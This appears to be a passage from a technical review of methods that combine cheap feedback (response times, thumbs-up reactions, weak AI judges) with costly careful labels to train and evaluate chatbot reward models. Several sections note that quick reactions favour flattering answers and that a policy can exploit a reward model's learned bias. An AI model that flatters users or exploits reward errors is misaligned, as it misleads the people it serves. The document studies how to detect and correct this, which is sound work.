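Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in real data from MultiPref, a collection of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They suspect that the recorded times were too long to be informative, because the workers also had to rate several qualities of each answer and justify their choices. Using agreement between annotators instead raised the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. However, MultiPref has four annotations for every comparison, and this signal is free only if a developer already pays for several.

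Response times may also help when annotators disagree. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, the average preference may favour the minority's choice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate that average, assuming that each person follows the drift-diffusion model with their own strength of preference.

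Even a perfectly measured response time shows only how strong the reaction was. People may choose a flattering answer quickly because it appeals at once, and a method that treats speed as strength would then score flattery higher. Response times can reduce the noise in quick choices, but they don't remove systematic disagreement with considered judgments. To remove that disagreement, a developer would have to use response time as an input to a teacher that predicts considered judgments, which none of these experiments did.

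### Gains with other causes

Provodin and colleagues re-ran several experiments that had reported gains from privileged information. In one, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary between two classes. With 200 training examples, distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95%, but with 2,000 examples ordinary training also reached 95%. Another reported gain, on recognising handwritten digits, disappeared when they trained all the models for more than the original 50 passes through the data. The original comparison had also unfairly favoured the student model, because its teacher had already trained for 50 passes.

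TRAM is a method in which two parts of a neural network share their early layers and only one receives the privileged information. In tests, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it did just as well with zeros in place of the privileged information. The benefit must therefore have come from the network's design.

Kaufmann and colleagues' results give a similar reason for caution. When they ranked real comparisons by random numbers instead of response times, the reward model predicted held-out choices from the same dataset better than their main Bradley-Terry baseline. The random ranking evidently reduced overfitting, but it gave no such advantage on the separate benchmark, where only informative signals helped.

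Provodin and colleagues tried distillation and TRAM on four real datasets, and neither method improved on ordinary training on any of them. One dataset came from an online shop, with clicks and additions to the cart as privileged information for predicting purchases. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 100, the teacher scored 73.2, the student scored 62.9, and a model trained without the clicks scored 63.1.

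A difference in training data may explain why this seems to contradict the Amazon results. Every training example in Provodin and colleagues' experiments had a label, whereas Yang and colleagues also trained their student on searches that led to no purchase, which they treated as unlabelled. Provodin and colleagues attribute Yang and colleagues' gains mainly to this unlabelled data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the student without privileged information used the same searches and gained much less. The evidence that privileged information helps is therefore weak when every item already has an expensive label, and better when most items have only a cheap signal.

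### Potential and realised gains

In the shop experiment, clicks were highly informative about purchases, yet the student gained nothing from them. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes the potential of privileged information from its realised gain. The potential is the improvement available to a model that could keep using the information after training, and the realised gain is the improvement that remains when the model has to work without it.

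PAC-Bayesian theory gives upper limits on a model's error on new data, based on its training error and on how far training has moved it from the developer's initial assumptions. Bokov and colleagues start with the range of models that the developer would consider before seeing any data. They calculate Z, the average of e^(−λ × training error) over that range, and Z*, the same average for models that also receive the privileged information. The measure of potential is

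ΔZ = log Z* − log Z

If ΔZ is positive, the guaranteed limit on error is lower for models with the privileged information. For the model that works without it, a positive ΔZ isn't enough. A sufficient condition for a lower limit is

ΔZ > λ × D

where D is the average increase in training error when the better-informed models lose the extra input. A developer can estimate both sides from the training data before choosing an algorithm.

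In the first test, a model had to learn the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was the cluster each point came from. As the researchers varied the overlap, ΔZ correlated at 0.91 with the improvement on new data. In the second test, the privileged information showed which of 50 training labels were likely unreliable. Both ΔZ and the gain in accuracy fell towards zero as the researchers added noise to that information.

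These tests are small, and in both the model could give up the privileged information without changing its parameters. They therefore support ΔZ as a measure of potential but hardly test the condition for the realised gain. The guarantees also require a training error with a fixed maximum, which neither experiment had, and reducing the upper limit on error doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. The averages may also be hard to compute for large models. Still, the analysis gives a reason not to judge a reaction by how well a teacher predicts with it.

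### When to use a reaction as side information

If a developer doesn't know how large the systematic error in reactions is, or expects it to differ between kinds of answers, reactions are safer as side information than as labels. The teacher then learns from considered judgments how much weight to give a thumbs-up, and it can learn to give less weight to a thumbs-up on a flattering answer.

For this to work, the teacher must receive the answer as well as the reaction, and the considered judgments must cover enough flattering answers to show how they differ from the reactions. If they cover none, the teacher will overrate flattery and the student will learn the same error. Any policy trained on the student's scores can then exploit it. Christiano's corrections would remove this error on average, provided that every kind of answer has some chance of receiving a considered judgment.

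Side information can also determine how much a model learns from each example without changing what it learns to predict. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained language models to imitate recorded solutions to programming problems. For each step, they measured how much more likely the recorded text became when the original model received a hint about the next action. The more the hint helped, the more weight they gave that step in training. One model solved as many of the test problems as with ordinary training, 59 out of 89, and kept more of its other abilities. A second model also kept more of those abilities but did somewhat worse on the programming problems. Developers could use reactions to set weights in the same way, but they would have to check that this didn't give flattering answers more weight.

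A developer can test whether reactions help by training three students on the same considered judgments and the same unlabelled answers. One student learns from a teacher given the real reactions, another from a teacher given reactions shuffled between answers, and the third from a teacher given none. The developer trains all three until they stop improving, then compares them on considered judgments of new answers. If shuffled reactions work as well as real ones, the gain comes from the training method, and collecting more reactions would waste money.

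## Dividing an evaluation budget between a weak and a strong rater

To find out whether reactions have improved a model, a developer needs considered judgments of new answers, so both training and evaluation use expensive labels. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide an evaluation budget between two raters. The weak rater is cheap but often wrong, like a small language model or a person reacting in a few seconds. The strong rater is expensive, like a person who checks the answer properly. The aim is to estimate the average strong rating, for example the share of prompts on which a new chatbot is better than the old one.

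### Correcting the weak rater

Every item gets a weak rating G. The developer then makes a random draw that sends the item to the strong rater with sampling probability π. If the strong rating is H, the item contributes

G + (H − G)/π if the item has a strong rating, and G otherwise

The estimate is the average of these contributions. The formula is Christiano's corrected target with only one expensive label, used here to estimate an average rather than to train a predictor.

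As in his chain, dividing each correction by π makes up for the items that don't get one, so an item's average contribution is H. The estimate is therefore unbiased whether the weak rater favours flattery on every prompt or only on personal questions.

Every item must have some chance of going to the strong rater. If personal questions are a quarter of the prompts and the developer never sends them to the strong rater, the weak rater's bias on those questions stays in the estimate.

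When every item has the same probability, this is essentially prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in 2023. In 2024, Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès let the probability vary between items and called this active statistical inference. Both methods leave the developer to decide how many strong ratings to buy for each weak one, whereas the 2025 work derives that number from the prices.

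### The best fixed rate

Let V be the variance of the strong ratings, M the mean squared error of the weak ratings (the average of (H − G)²) and T the number of items. The expected squared error of the estimate is

[V − M + average of (H − G)²/π] / T

Raising π reduces the last term in the brackets, but it also makes each item more expensive, so the developer can afford fewer of them. If π is the same for all items and R is the cost ratio, the best value is

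π = √( (1/R) × M/(V − M) )

Suppose the strong ratings have a variance of 1, the weak rater's mean squared error is 0.5, and a strong rating costs 100 times as much as a weak one. The best rate of strong rating is √(0.01 × 0.5/0.5) = 0.1. Each item costs 1 unit for the weak rating and on average 10 for the strong one, so a budget of 10,000 units pays for 909 items, about 91 of them with strong ratings. The expected squared error is (0.5 + 0.5/0.1)/909, or about 0.006. This is about 61% of the 0.01 error from spending the whole budget on 100 strong ratings. The developer would need about 16,500 units to do as well with strong ratings alone.

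The developer only needs to know the best rate roughly. At 5% or 20%, half or double that rate, the remaining error is only 63%. At 1%, however, it is 101%, and the money spent on weak ratings is wasted.

If M is almost as large as V, the best rate is 1, which means asking the strong rater every time. A rater who gave every item the true average rating would have a mean squared error of V, so a weak rater with that much error adds nothing.

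The 61% matches the figure for a correlation of 0.7 in the earlier table on how many cheap labels to buy, because the two calculations agree when the weak ratings have no overall lean. A constant lean didn't affect the earlier calculation, but it affects this one because M includes it and the number of strong ratings varies by chance. In the example, a lean of half a standard deviation would raise M to 0.75 and the remaining error to 84%, even at the new best rate. The estimate would be noisier but still unbiased. A developer can avoid most of this extra error by rescaling the weak ratings to match a small set of strong ones, as Angelopoulos and colleagues did in their experiments.

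### Sampling more where the weak rater is worse

Weak raters do better on some items than on others. A quick reader may judge a recipe well and a medical answer badly. Let u be the expected squared error of the weak rating on a particular item. The item adds u/π to the error, and its expected cost rises in proportion to π. At the best allocation, one more unit of money must reduce the error equally wherever the developer spends it, which makes u/π² the same for all items. The sampling probability is therefore proportional to √u:

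π = γ × √u, where γ = √( (1/R) / (V − M) )

Suppose personal questions are again a quarter of the prompts. The weak rater's expected squared error is 1.7 on them and 0.1 on the other prompts, so the average is still 0.5. The rule sends about 18% of the personal questions and 4.5% of the others to the strong rater, so personal questions are sampled only about four times as often even though their squared error is 17 times as large. The remaining error falls from 61% to 40%.

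If the formula gives a probability above 1 for some items, the developer always asks the strong rater about them and recalculates γ for the rest. In the full version of the rule, the strong rater sees every item whose √u is above a threshold τ. Below the threshold the probability is still γ√u, with

γ = √( (1/R + share of items above τ) / (V − average of u, counting items above τ as 0) )

but never more than 1/τ. There is no formula for the best threshold, so the developer tries a range of values and keeps the one with the smallest predicted error.

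With the threshold, a developer can use a weak rater who is useless on average. Suppose the squared error on personal questions is 4.2 instead of 1.7. The average is then 1.125, which is more than the variance of the strong ratings, so the best fixed rate is 100%. The item-dependent rule sends every personal question and about 17% of the others to the strong rater. This leaves 53% of the error, because the weak rater is still reliable on three quarters of the prompts.

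Yes-or-no ratings limit how much the item-dependent rule can save. Even a developer who knew which weak ratings were wrong would have to pay the strong rater to correct a large share of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the remaining error can't fall much below the share of items the weak rater gets wrong. If the weak rater is wrong on 20% of items, the remaining error stays at about 20%. In practice, nobody knows in advance which ratings are wrong.

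### Results on real data

The main test estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The strong rating was the majority verdict of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, five with the answers in each order. The weak rater was Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model fine-tuned to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of chatbots. Because both raters were language models, the test shows that the method works when a small model imitates a larger one, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with quick human ratings.

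To estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, the item-dependent rule needed about 40% of the budget that strong ratings alone would have needed. Another version of the data contained only the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. On that version, the item-dependent rule needed about 50% of the budget for strong ratings alone, but its advantage over the fixed rate was larger than on the full data, as the theory predicts when items differ more in difficulty.

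One test used human ratings as the strong labels for whether answers to questions were correct and supported by a cited document. Both rules beat using strong ratings alone, but the item-dependent rule was only slightly better than the fixed rate. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the two rules did about equally well, and both did much better than strong ratings alone. On multilingual summaries, the weak rater was poor and neither rule saved much, though even perfect knowledge of the weak rater's errors would have saved little.

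In several of the other tests, perfect knowledge of the errors would have helped a lot, so the item-dependent rule often fell short because the developer's estimates of u were poor. The researchers usually estimated u as G(1 − G), where G is the weak rater's probability of a yes. This is correct if the probabilities are accurate, but it gives a u near zero when the rater is confidently wrong.

### The cold start

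Before buying any ratings, a developer doesn't know V, M or u. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two solutions to this cold-start problem. In the Chatbot Arena test just described, they borrowed all the settings from comparisons between other chatbots. In the other tests, they collected strong ratings for the first 200 items, used them to estimate the settings, and then switched to the chosen rule. Those 200 ratings also counted towards the final estimate. Both rules still beat strong ratings alone, but by a smaller margin.

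At 100 units each, the 200 ratings cost 20,000 units, twice the whole budget in the running example. A developer with only 10,000 units would do better to guess a fixed rate, since a guess that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm.

Borrowed settings can waste money, but they can't bias the estimate if the corrections still come from strong ratings of the new items. Borrowing the corrections is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the assumptions used to correct a judge may hold for one model and fail for another, so comparisons between two models are more fragile than a score for one. For example, a correction for a reader's bias towards flattery, measured on the old chatbot, may be too small for a new one that flatters more.

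### When the uncertainty estimates are wrong

The error formula divides each squared error by its sampling probability. If the weak rater is badly wrong on an item the developer thought was safe, a large number is divided by a very small one. The table shows the effect in the personal-questions example. In the overconfident rows, the developer wrongly believes the weak rater is most reliable on personal questions. The mixed rows average the developer's chosen rates with a uniform rate that gives the same number of strong ratings.

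| Estimates of u | Strong ratings, personal questions | Strong ratings, other questions | Error compared with strong ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18% | 4.5% | 40% |
| Correct, half mixed with uniform | 13% | 6.2% | 44% |
| None, uniform sampling | 8% | 8% | 61% |
| Overconfident, half mixed with uniform | 4.4% | 8.9% | 97% |
| Overconfident | 1% | 10% | 383% |

Mixing in uniform sampling sacrifices very little precision when the estimates of u are correct, and it prevents most of the damage when they are overconfident. The final estimate is unbiased in every row, so a developer with bad estimates of u gets a wide confidence interval, which at least makes the problem visible.

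Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, developed a way to choose how much to mix the item-dependent rates with a uniform rate. The developer first collects strong ratings for an initial batch and fits a model that predicts the weak rater's squared error on each item. The developer then calculates the predicted error for a series of compromises between the two sets of rates, all with the same expected number of strong ratings, and picks the compromise with the lowest. The version that worked best uses a weighted geometric average, so the halfway compromise reduces a tenfold difference between two rates to about threefold.

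If the item-dependent rates come from the same error model, they are the best rates whenever its predictions are right. This procedure therefore always favours them, even when the predictions are wrong. To correct this, Li and colleagues assume that the predictions may be wrong by up to some total amount, and choose the compromise with the smallest error in the worst case. They set that amount by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data held back from fitting.

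With enough data and an accurate estimate of the best compromise between uniform sampling and the original item-dependent rule, the robust rule gives a result no noisier than either. This guarantee does not cover small samples, so the researchers tested those experimentally. Using a survey taken after the 2020 American presidential election, they estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, with a model that predicted each person's answer from demographic data. When the initial batch was small, the original item-dependent rule did worse than uniform sampling. The robust rule was never worse than either, and it moved away from uniform sampling as the batch grew. They found a similar pattern with census data on age and income.

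They also used the method to estimate how common misinformation was in news headlines, how common right-leaning bias was in articles, and how hedging words affect the politeness of requests. GPT-4o supplied the weak labels and stated its confidence in each one. Setting the sampling rates directly from that confidence often gave wide intervals, because GPT-4o was confident about wrong labels. The robust rule was essentially never worse than uniform sampling on these tasks and was sometimes much better. It still requires choosing how wrong the error model might be, and a poor choice can push the rates too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

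Newer evidence indicates that the item-dependent part may contribute little. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, re-ran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the election survey. Uniform sampling alone produced slightly narrower confidence intervals than the original setting, which gave equal weight to the item-dependent and uniform rates. On two more real datasets and an artificial one, uniform sampling was about as good as the mixture and often better. The election result averages only ten runs, and Sfyraki and Wang did not test the cost-optimal rule or the robust one. Even so, a developer should want evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good before relying on them. The fixed rate doesn't need these estimates, and it produced most of the savings on several of Angelopoulos and colleagues' datasets.

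Good sampling also can't replace a correction for bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test in which a biased language model compared pairs of items to find the best ones. With 120 comparisons, choosing the pairs cleverly raised the share of the best items found from 50% to only 51%, because it just made a wrong ranking more precise. Adding a statistical model of the judge's bias raised the share to 61% without clever choices and to 82% with them.

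### A limit when the judge knows no more than the chatbot

The saving depends on how accurate the weak rater is, however well a developer chooses the rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of strong labels needed. This holds for any unbiased method of correcting yes-or-no ratings, even if the judge's ratings are free and unlimited.

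Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and so does the judge. The judge helps most if it makes its mistakes on different questions from the chatbot. The two then disagree on 20% of the questions, but the chatbot is wrong on only half of those. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones is 0.44, so with unlimited free marks, each strong label is worth 1/(1 − 0.44), or 1.8 labels without a judge. This figure approaches the limit of 2 as the judge and the chatbot become more accurate. A judge that was wrong on only 5% of the questions could make each strong label worth up to 2.7.

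Savings were smaller in practice. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Their proof applies to any cheap yes-or-no score, including crowdworkers' ratings when the strong rater is an expert. It therefore also covers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a hurried user who is guessing whether a medical answer is correct. As chatbots become more accurate than such users, the users' ratings can save fewer expert labels. They may still be worth buying, since cutting the number of expert labels by a third or a half saves a lot of money, but making the users' ratings cheaper can't raise the saving in expert labels above the limit.

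A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't rule out a large bias. If a judge agrees with experts on 85% of items, its average score for a model can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could misrank two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 points. A judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Chatbot A gets those 60 right and 10 more, and chatbot B gets the same 60 right and 20 more. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so A scores 90 and B scores 80, although their true scores are 70 and 80. When Llama-3 70B, a model with 79% accuracy on MMLU, supplied the answers used for grading, the ranking of the ten best models changed considerably.

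The factor-of-two limit assumes that the strong labels go to a random sample of items. Item-dependent sampling can do better. In the example with two 90% accuracies, the chatbot is wrong only where the judge disagrees with it, so a developer who knew this could check only the disagreements. Each label would then be worth nine labels from a random sample without a judge. But the judge and the chatbot are likely to share some mistakes, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to be wrong on the same items. If they share 2 of the 10 mistakes that each makes per 100 questions, the developer has to check many of the agreements as well, and each label is worth about 2.1 labels from a random sample without a judge, compared with 1.5 for random sampling with the same judge.

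### Splitting the budget between comparisons and full labels

A person can also give a judgment that is quicker than a full label but still takes some effort. In content moderation, for example, two models may each propose a risk score for a post. A moderator can glance at the post and say which score looks closer, or investigate it and assign the correct score. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for dividing a budget between these two tasks, called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL).

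The models' predictions are free and a comparison costs 1 unit. If a full label costs c units, the budget constraint is

c × (number of full labels) + (number of comparisons) ≤ budget

PCAL requires the developer to already have a batch of fully labelled items. It uses half of the batch to estimate how well the item's features, the two predictions and the comparison predict what the developer needs for the final estimate. It uses the other half to search for the sampling probabilities that would make that estimate least noisy within the budget. Each new item then has its own probabilities of getting a full label, only a comparison, or nothing, and a random draw decides which. The probability of a full label is always above zero.

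Finally, PCAL estimates the target from the full labels, weighting each by the inverse of its sampling probability, and uses the comparisons and free predictions to reduce the noise. In large samples, with enough data in the initial batch, this estimate is essentially never worse than one obtained by spending the whole budget on full labels for randomly chosen items, even if the models used to reduce the noise are poor.

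Comparisons can't replace full labels entirely. As the probability of a full label approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit, unless the comparison and the free information already reveal everything the full label would. Whether comparisons are worth buying at all depends on price. If every item has the same chance of each kind of label, the best allocation includes some comparisons whenever

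c > (extra information from a full label) / (extra information from a comparison)

Both quantities are measured relative to the free predictions. Suppose the developer wants an average score, and the features and free predictions explain 50% of the variation in true scores. A comparison raises this to 55% and a full label raises it to 100%, so the gains are 5 and 50 percentage points. The full label's gain is ten times as large, so the developer should buy some comparisons if a full label costs more than ten times as much as a comparison.

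Dong and colleagues tested PCAL by estimating how hedging phrases such as "I think" relate to politeness in 5,512 online requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The full label for each request was the average of five people's politeness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 25. GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the free predictions. Each run used 1,000 requests for the initial batch and 2,000 others for the main stage. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times and set the cost of a full label at 20, 50, 100 or 200 times that of a comparison.

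At a price of 100, PCAL gave the narrowest confidence intervals. A simpler version that ignored differences between items came second, and both were clearly better than buying only full labels. The intervals contained the correct value about 90% of the time, as intended. The pattern was similar at the other prices. But the budget excluded the 1,000 labels in the initial batch, which were not used in the final estimate, so the comparison leaves out a large part of what a developer starting from nothing would pay.

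In this test, the researchers calculated each comparison from the human score, by checking which model's prediction was closer to it, instead of asking people to compare the predictions. PCAL's theory also assumes that the comparison is a fixed function of the full label and the two predictions. If the true score is 14 and the predictions are 12 and 18, the comparison must favour 12. A hurried reader who is charmed by a flattering request might pick 18, but the assumption rules out any systematic disagreement between quick comparisons and full labels.

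With real comparisons, the assumption could bias the result. PCAL would calculate the comparison from the score on fully labelled items and use people's actual choices on the others. If people lean towards the more flattering prediction, the two sets of comparisons would differ, and PCAL would treat the difference as information about the true scores. The developer could not detect this, because no item would have both a real comparison and a full label.

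A developer can fix this by collecting an actual quick comparison on every item that gets a full label, before the rater investigates it. This adds only one unit to the cost of each full label. The developer can then use the fully labelled items to learn how people's comparisons relate to the true scores and correct for the lean, as in Christiano's chain. If the lean made comparisons less informative, their measured value would also fall, and the budget would shift towards full labels.

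## Which preference pairs are worth a careful label

Most of the pairs a reward model learns from will never get a careful label. The developer has to decide which pairs should get one and how to use those few labels in handling the rest.

### A small verified set for 40 million pairs

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs of chatbot answers from more than 40 public sources. The cheap label was the preference already recorded for each pair, often by a language model. The expensive label came from a trained annotator, who had to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code.

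A verdict took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 verdicts a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At those prices, they would cost between $8,000 and $82,000. The annotators at least checked what could be checked, though five minutes is short for a considered judgment.

The first stage began with 80,000 pairs from the team's earlier work. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Annotators verified part of the set, correcting both the descriptions and the preferences, and these pairs became the "gold" data. Language models labelled the rest, which became the "silver" data.

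The team then repeated a cycle eight times. They trained a reward model on the silver data and tested it on the gold data. For every gold pair that the model ranked wrongly, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For pairs it ranked correctly, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models labelled the new pairs by vote, after seeing similar gold pairs as examples. Annotators also kept adding gold pairs. This stage produced about a million pairs.

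The second stage dealt with the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's recorded preference, the pair skipped relabelling. Otherwise, language models judged it, again using gold examples. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a second check on the recorded preferences. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

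In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed set did not improve the model. With curated pairs, performance kept rising as the dataset grew. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The table gives the final results as percentages. The last column covers pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

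| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Worse answer has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (the team's earlier model) | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 71.6 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (previous best) | 73.8 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | 88.6 | 93.5 |

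For the last row, the team added discarded pairs with the recorded preference reversed. Many of the original labels were evidently wrong.

### What the ablations isolate

In one ablation, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, each in a different way, to test how much the labelling method mattered. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when they also had the language models' descriptions, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. The sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is too large for that. The comparison doesn't adjust for cost, and the full protocol presumably takes longer per label.

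Another ablation removed people from the filtering. After eight rounds, filtering with only language models and a reward model gave a score of 74.2. With human guidance the score was 79.0, and adding reversed pairs raised it to 83.0.

Neither test shows whether retrieving pairs similar to the model's mistakes was better than choosing pairs at random. In the first-round tests, the unverified pairs were a random sample. The 0.9-point gain that Liu and colleagues attribute to adaptive retrieval came from showing gold examples to the language models that did the labelling. Their results are therefore strong evidence for careful labels, but they provide little evidence about which pairs should get them.

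Their suggested allocation also exceeds its $50,000 budget. They propose 50,000 gold pairs at 50 cents each, 500,000 silver pairs at 5 cents and several million second-stage pairs at 1 cent, but the gold and silver pairs alone cost $50,000. Reducing the silver set to 300,000 pairs would leave $10,000, enough for a million second-stage pairs.

### Finding the attentive users

Users can supply comparisons for free, and they often know more about their own questions than an annotator does. But nobody pays them to read both answers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find users whose choices are worth keeping, without asking an expert to review each one.

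The trick is to generate the two answers with different models, A and B, of which A is usually better. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a careful judge would prefer A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for a careful judge. Then

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of how attentiveness varies across users, for instance that some are careful and others careless. For each user, it calculates how probable each level of attentiveness is, given how often that person picked A. It uses these probabilities to update the estimate for the whole population, then repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The developer keeps the choices of users whose attentiveness is likely to be above some threshold and discards the rest. The calculation doesn't use the text of the questions or answers.

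Suppose μ is 0.74 and each user makes 50 comparisons. A careful user picks A 37 times on average, and a random clicker picks it 25 times. If the two types are equally common, someone who picked A 35 times has a 98% chance of being careful, and someone who picked it 30 times has a 21% chance.

Cai and Li simulated 400 such users, with a reward model making the careful choices, and trained a language model on the results with DPO. Keeping only the 80% of users who ranked highest for attentiveness shrank the dataset but raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one in four settings, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%.

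The filter relies on a difference between A and B to tell careful users from careless ones. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5, the two groups looked alike, and filtering left the win rate at 59%. Keeping only the users who really were the most attentive would have raised it to 67%.

The choices alone can't determine μ, because fully attentive users with a μ of 0.6 pick A as often as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest that engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. Fifty labels would give a standard error of about 6 points when μ is 0.74.

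The method removes noise but can miss systematic disagreement, because it assumes that careless users choose at random. If A is the more flattering model, someone who always picks flattery will pick A nearly every time, and the method will rank them among the most attentive users. The careful labels can partly check for this because, under the method's assumption, carelessness can only move a user's choices towards 50%. If experts prefer A in 60% of comparisons and users pick it in 80%, inattention can't explain the gap, and the users must be responding to something that the experts don't value.

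### Close calls or clear contrasts

With a fixed number of labels, a developer could recheck some items instead of labelling new ones. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways of using 12,000 labels on language tasks. Labelling 4,000 items three times each was the worst choice. A better plan was to label 10,000 items once, train a model, and use the other 2,000 labels to recheck the 1,000 items that the model fitted worst. But this barely beat labelling 12,000 items once, by 81.6 to 81.5 on detecting offensive statements and by 59.1 to 58.7 on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

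A natural choice is to label the preference pairs whose two answers get the closest predicted scores from the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. Other things being equal, a comparison at 50% is about five times as informative as one at 95%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea, and its guarantee on the number of labels needed depends on how hard the problem is.

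Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, using a language model that generated eight answers to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs. They measured how much previous DPO training had raised each answer's log-probability, and the predicted margin was the difference between the two answers in a pair. A reward model supplied the labels in place of a human. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on the pairs with the largest margins worked worst. Over three rounds, the model trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

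They also compared ways of dividing 30,000 prompts among the three rounds. These are the win rates against GPT-4's answers:

| Prompts in each round | Judged by the simulated labeller | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000 in every round | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend spending more in early rounds, because a better early model writes better answers for later models to learn from. Both judges ranked late spending last. But the simulated labeller slightly favoured equal spending over early spending, and all the differences are small.

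Later work disagrees about margins. *Less is More* (2025) gives low priority to any pair with a small margin in even one source of scores. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that pairs too difficult for a model harmed its training, although larger models could benefit from harder pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that ambiguous pairs are useful if the training method treats them differently.

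In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), two selection rules that favour large predicted differences in quality matched or beat older methods with as little as one sixth of the labels. One likely reason this differs from Yang and colleagues' result is the source of the answers. Their answers all came from one model, and even in the pairs with the largest margins, the answer favoured by the margin matched the labeller's choice only 63% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models of very different ability, so a large predicted gap was more likely to be real. A language model supplied their labels too.

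The two kinds of margin may also measure different things. A reward model's margin estimates how much better one answer is than the other, and the policy's margin measures how strongly the policy already prefers that answer. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) recommends pairs where the two margins differ, because the policy has more to learn from them.

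Active selection may not be worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain and then the pairs with the largest margins. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It helped one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random pairs. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) also notes that in the original experiments with human preferences, choosing comparisons on which several reward models disagreed sometimes made the results worse.

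Most of these experiments use the same cost for every label. Real annotators are slower and less consistent on close comparisons, so labels for near-ties would cost more and be noisier than in the simulations.

### Confident where the reactions mislead

Margin and uncertainty rules have a more serious weakness when the reward model has learned from reactions, because they use the model's own predictions to decide which predictions need checking. If nearly everyone reacts well to a certain kind of bad answer, the model will confidently rate those answers highly, and the rule will never send them for review.

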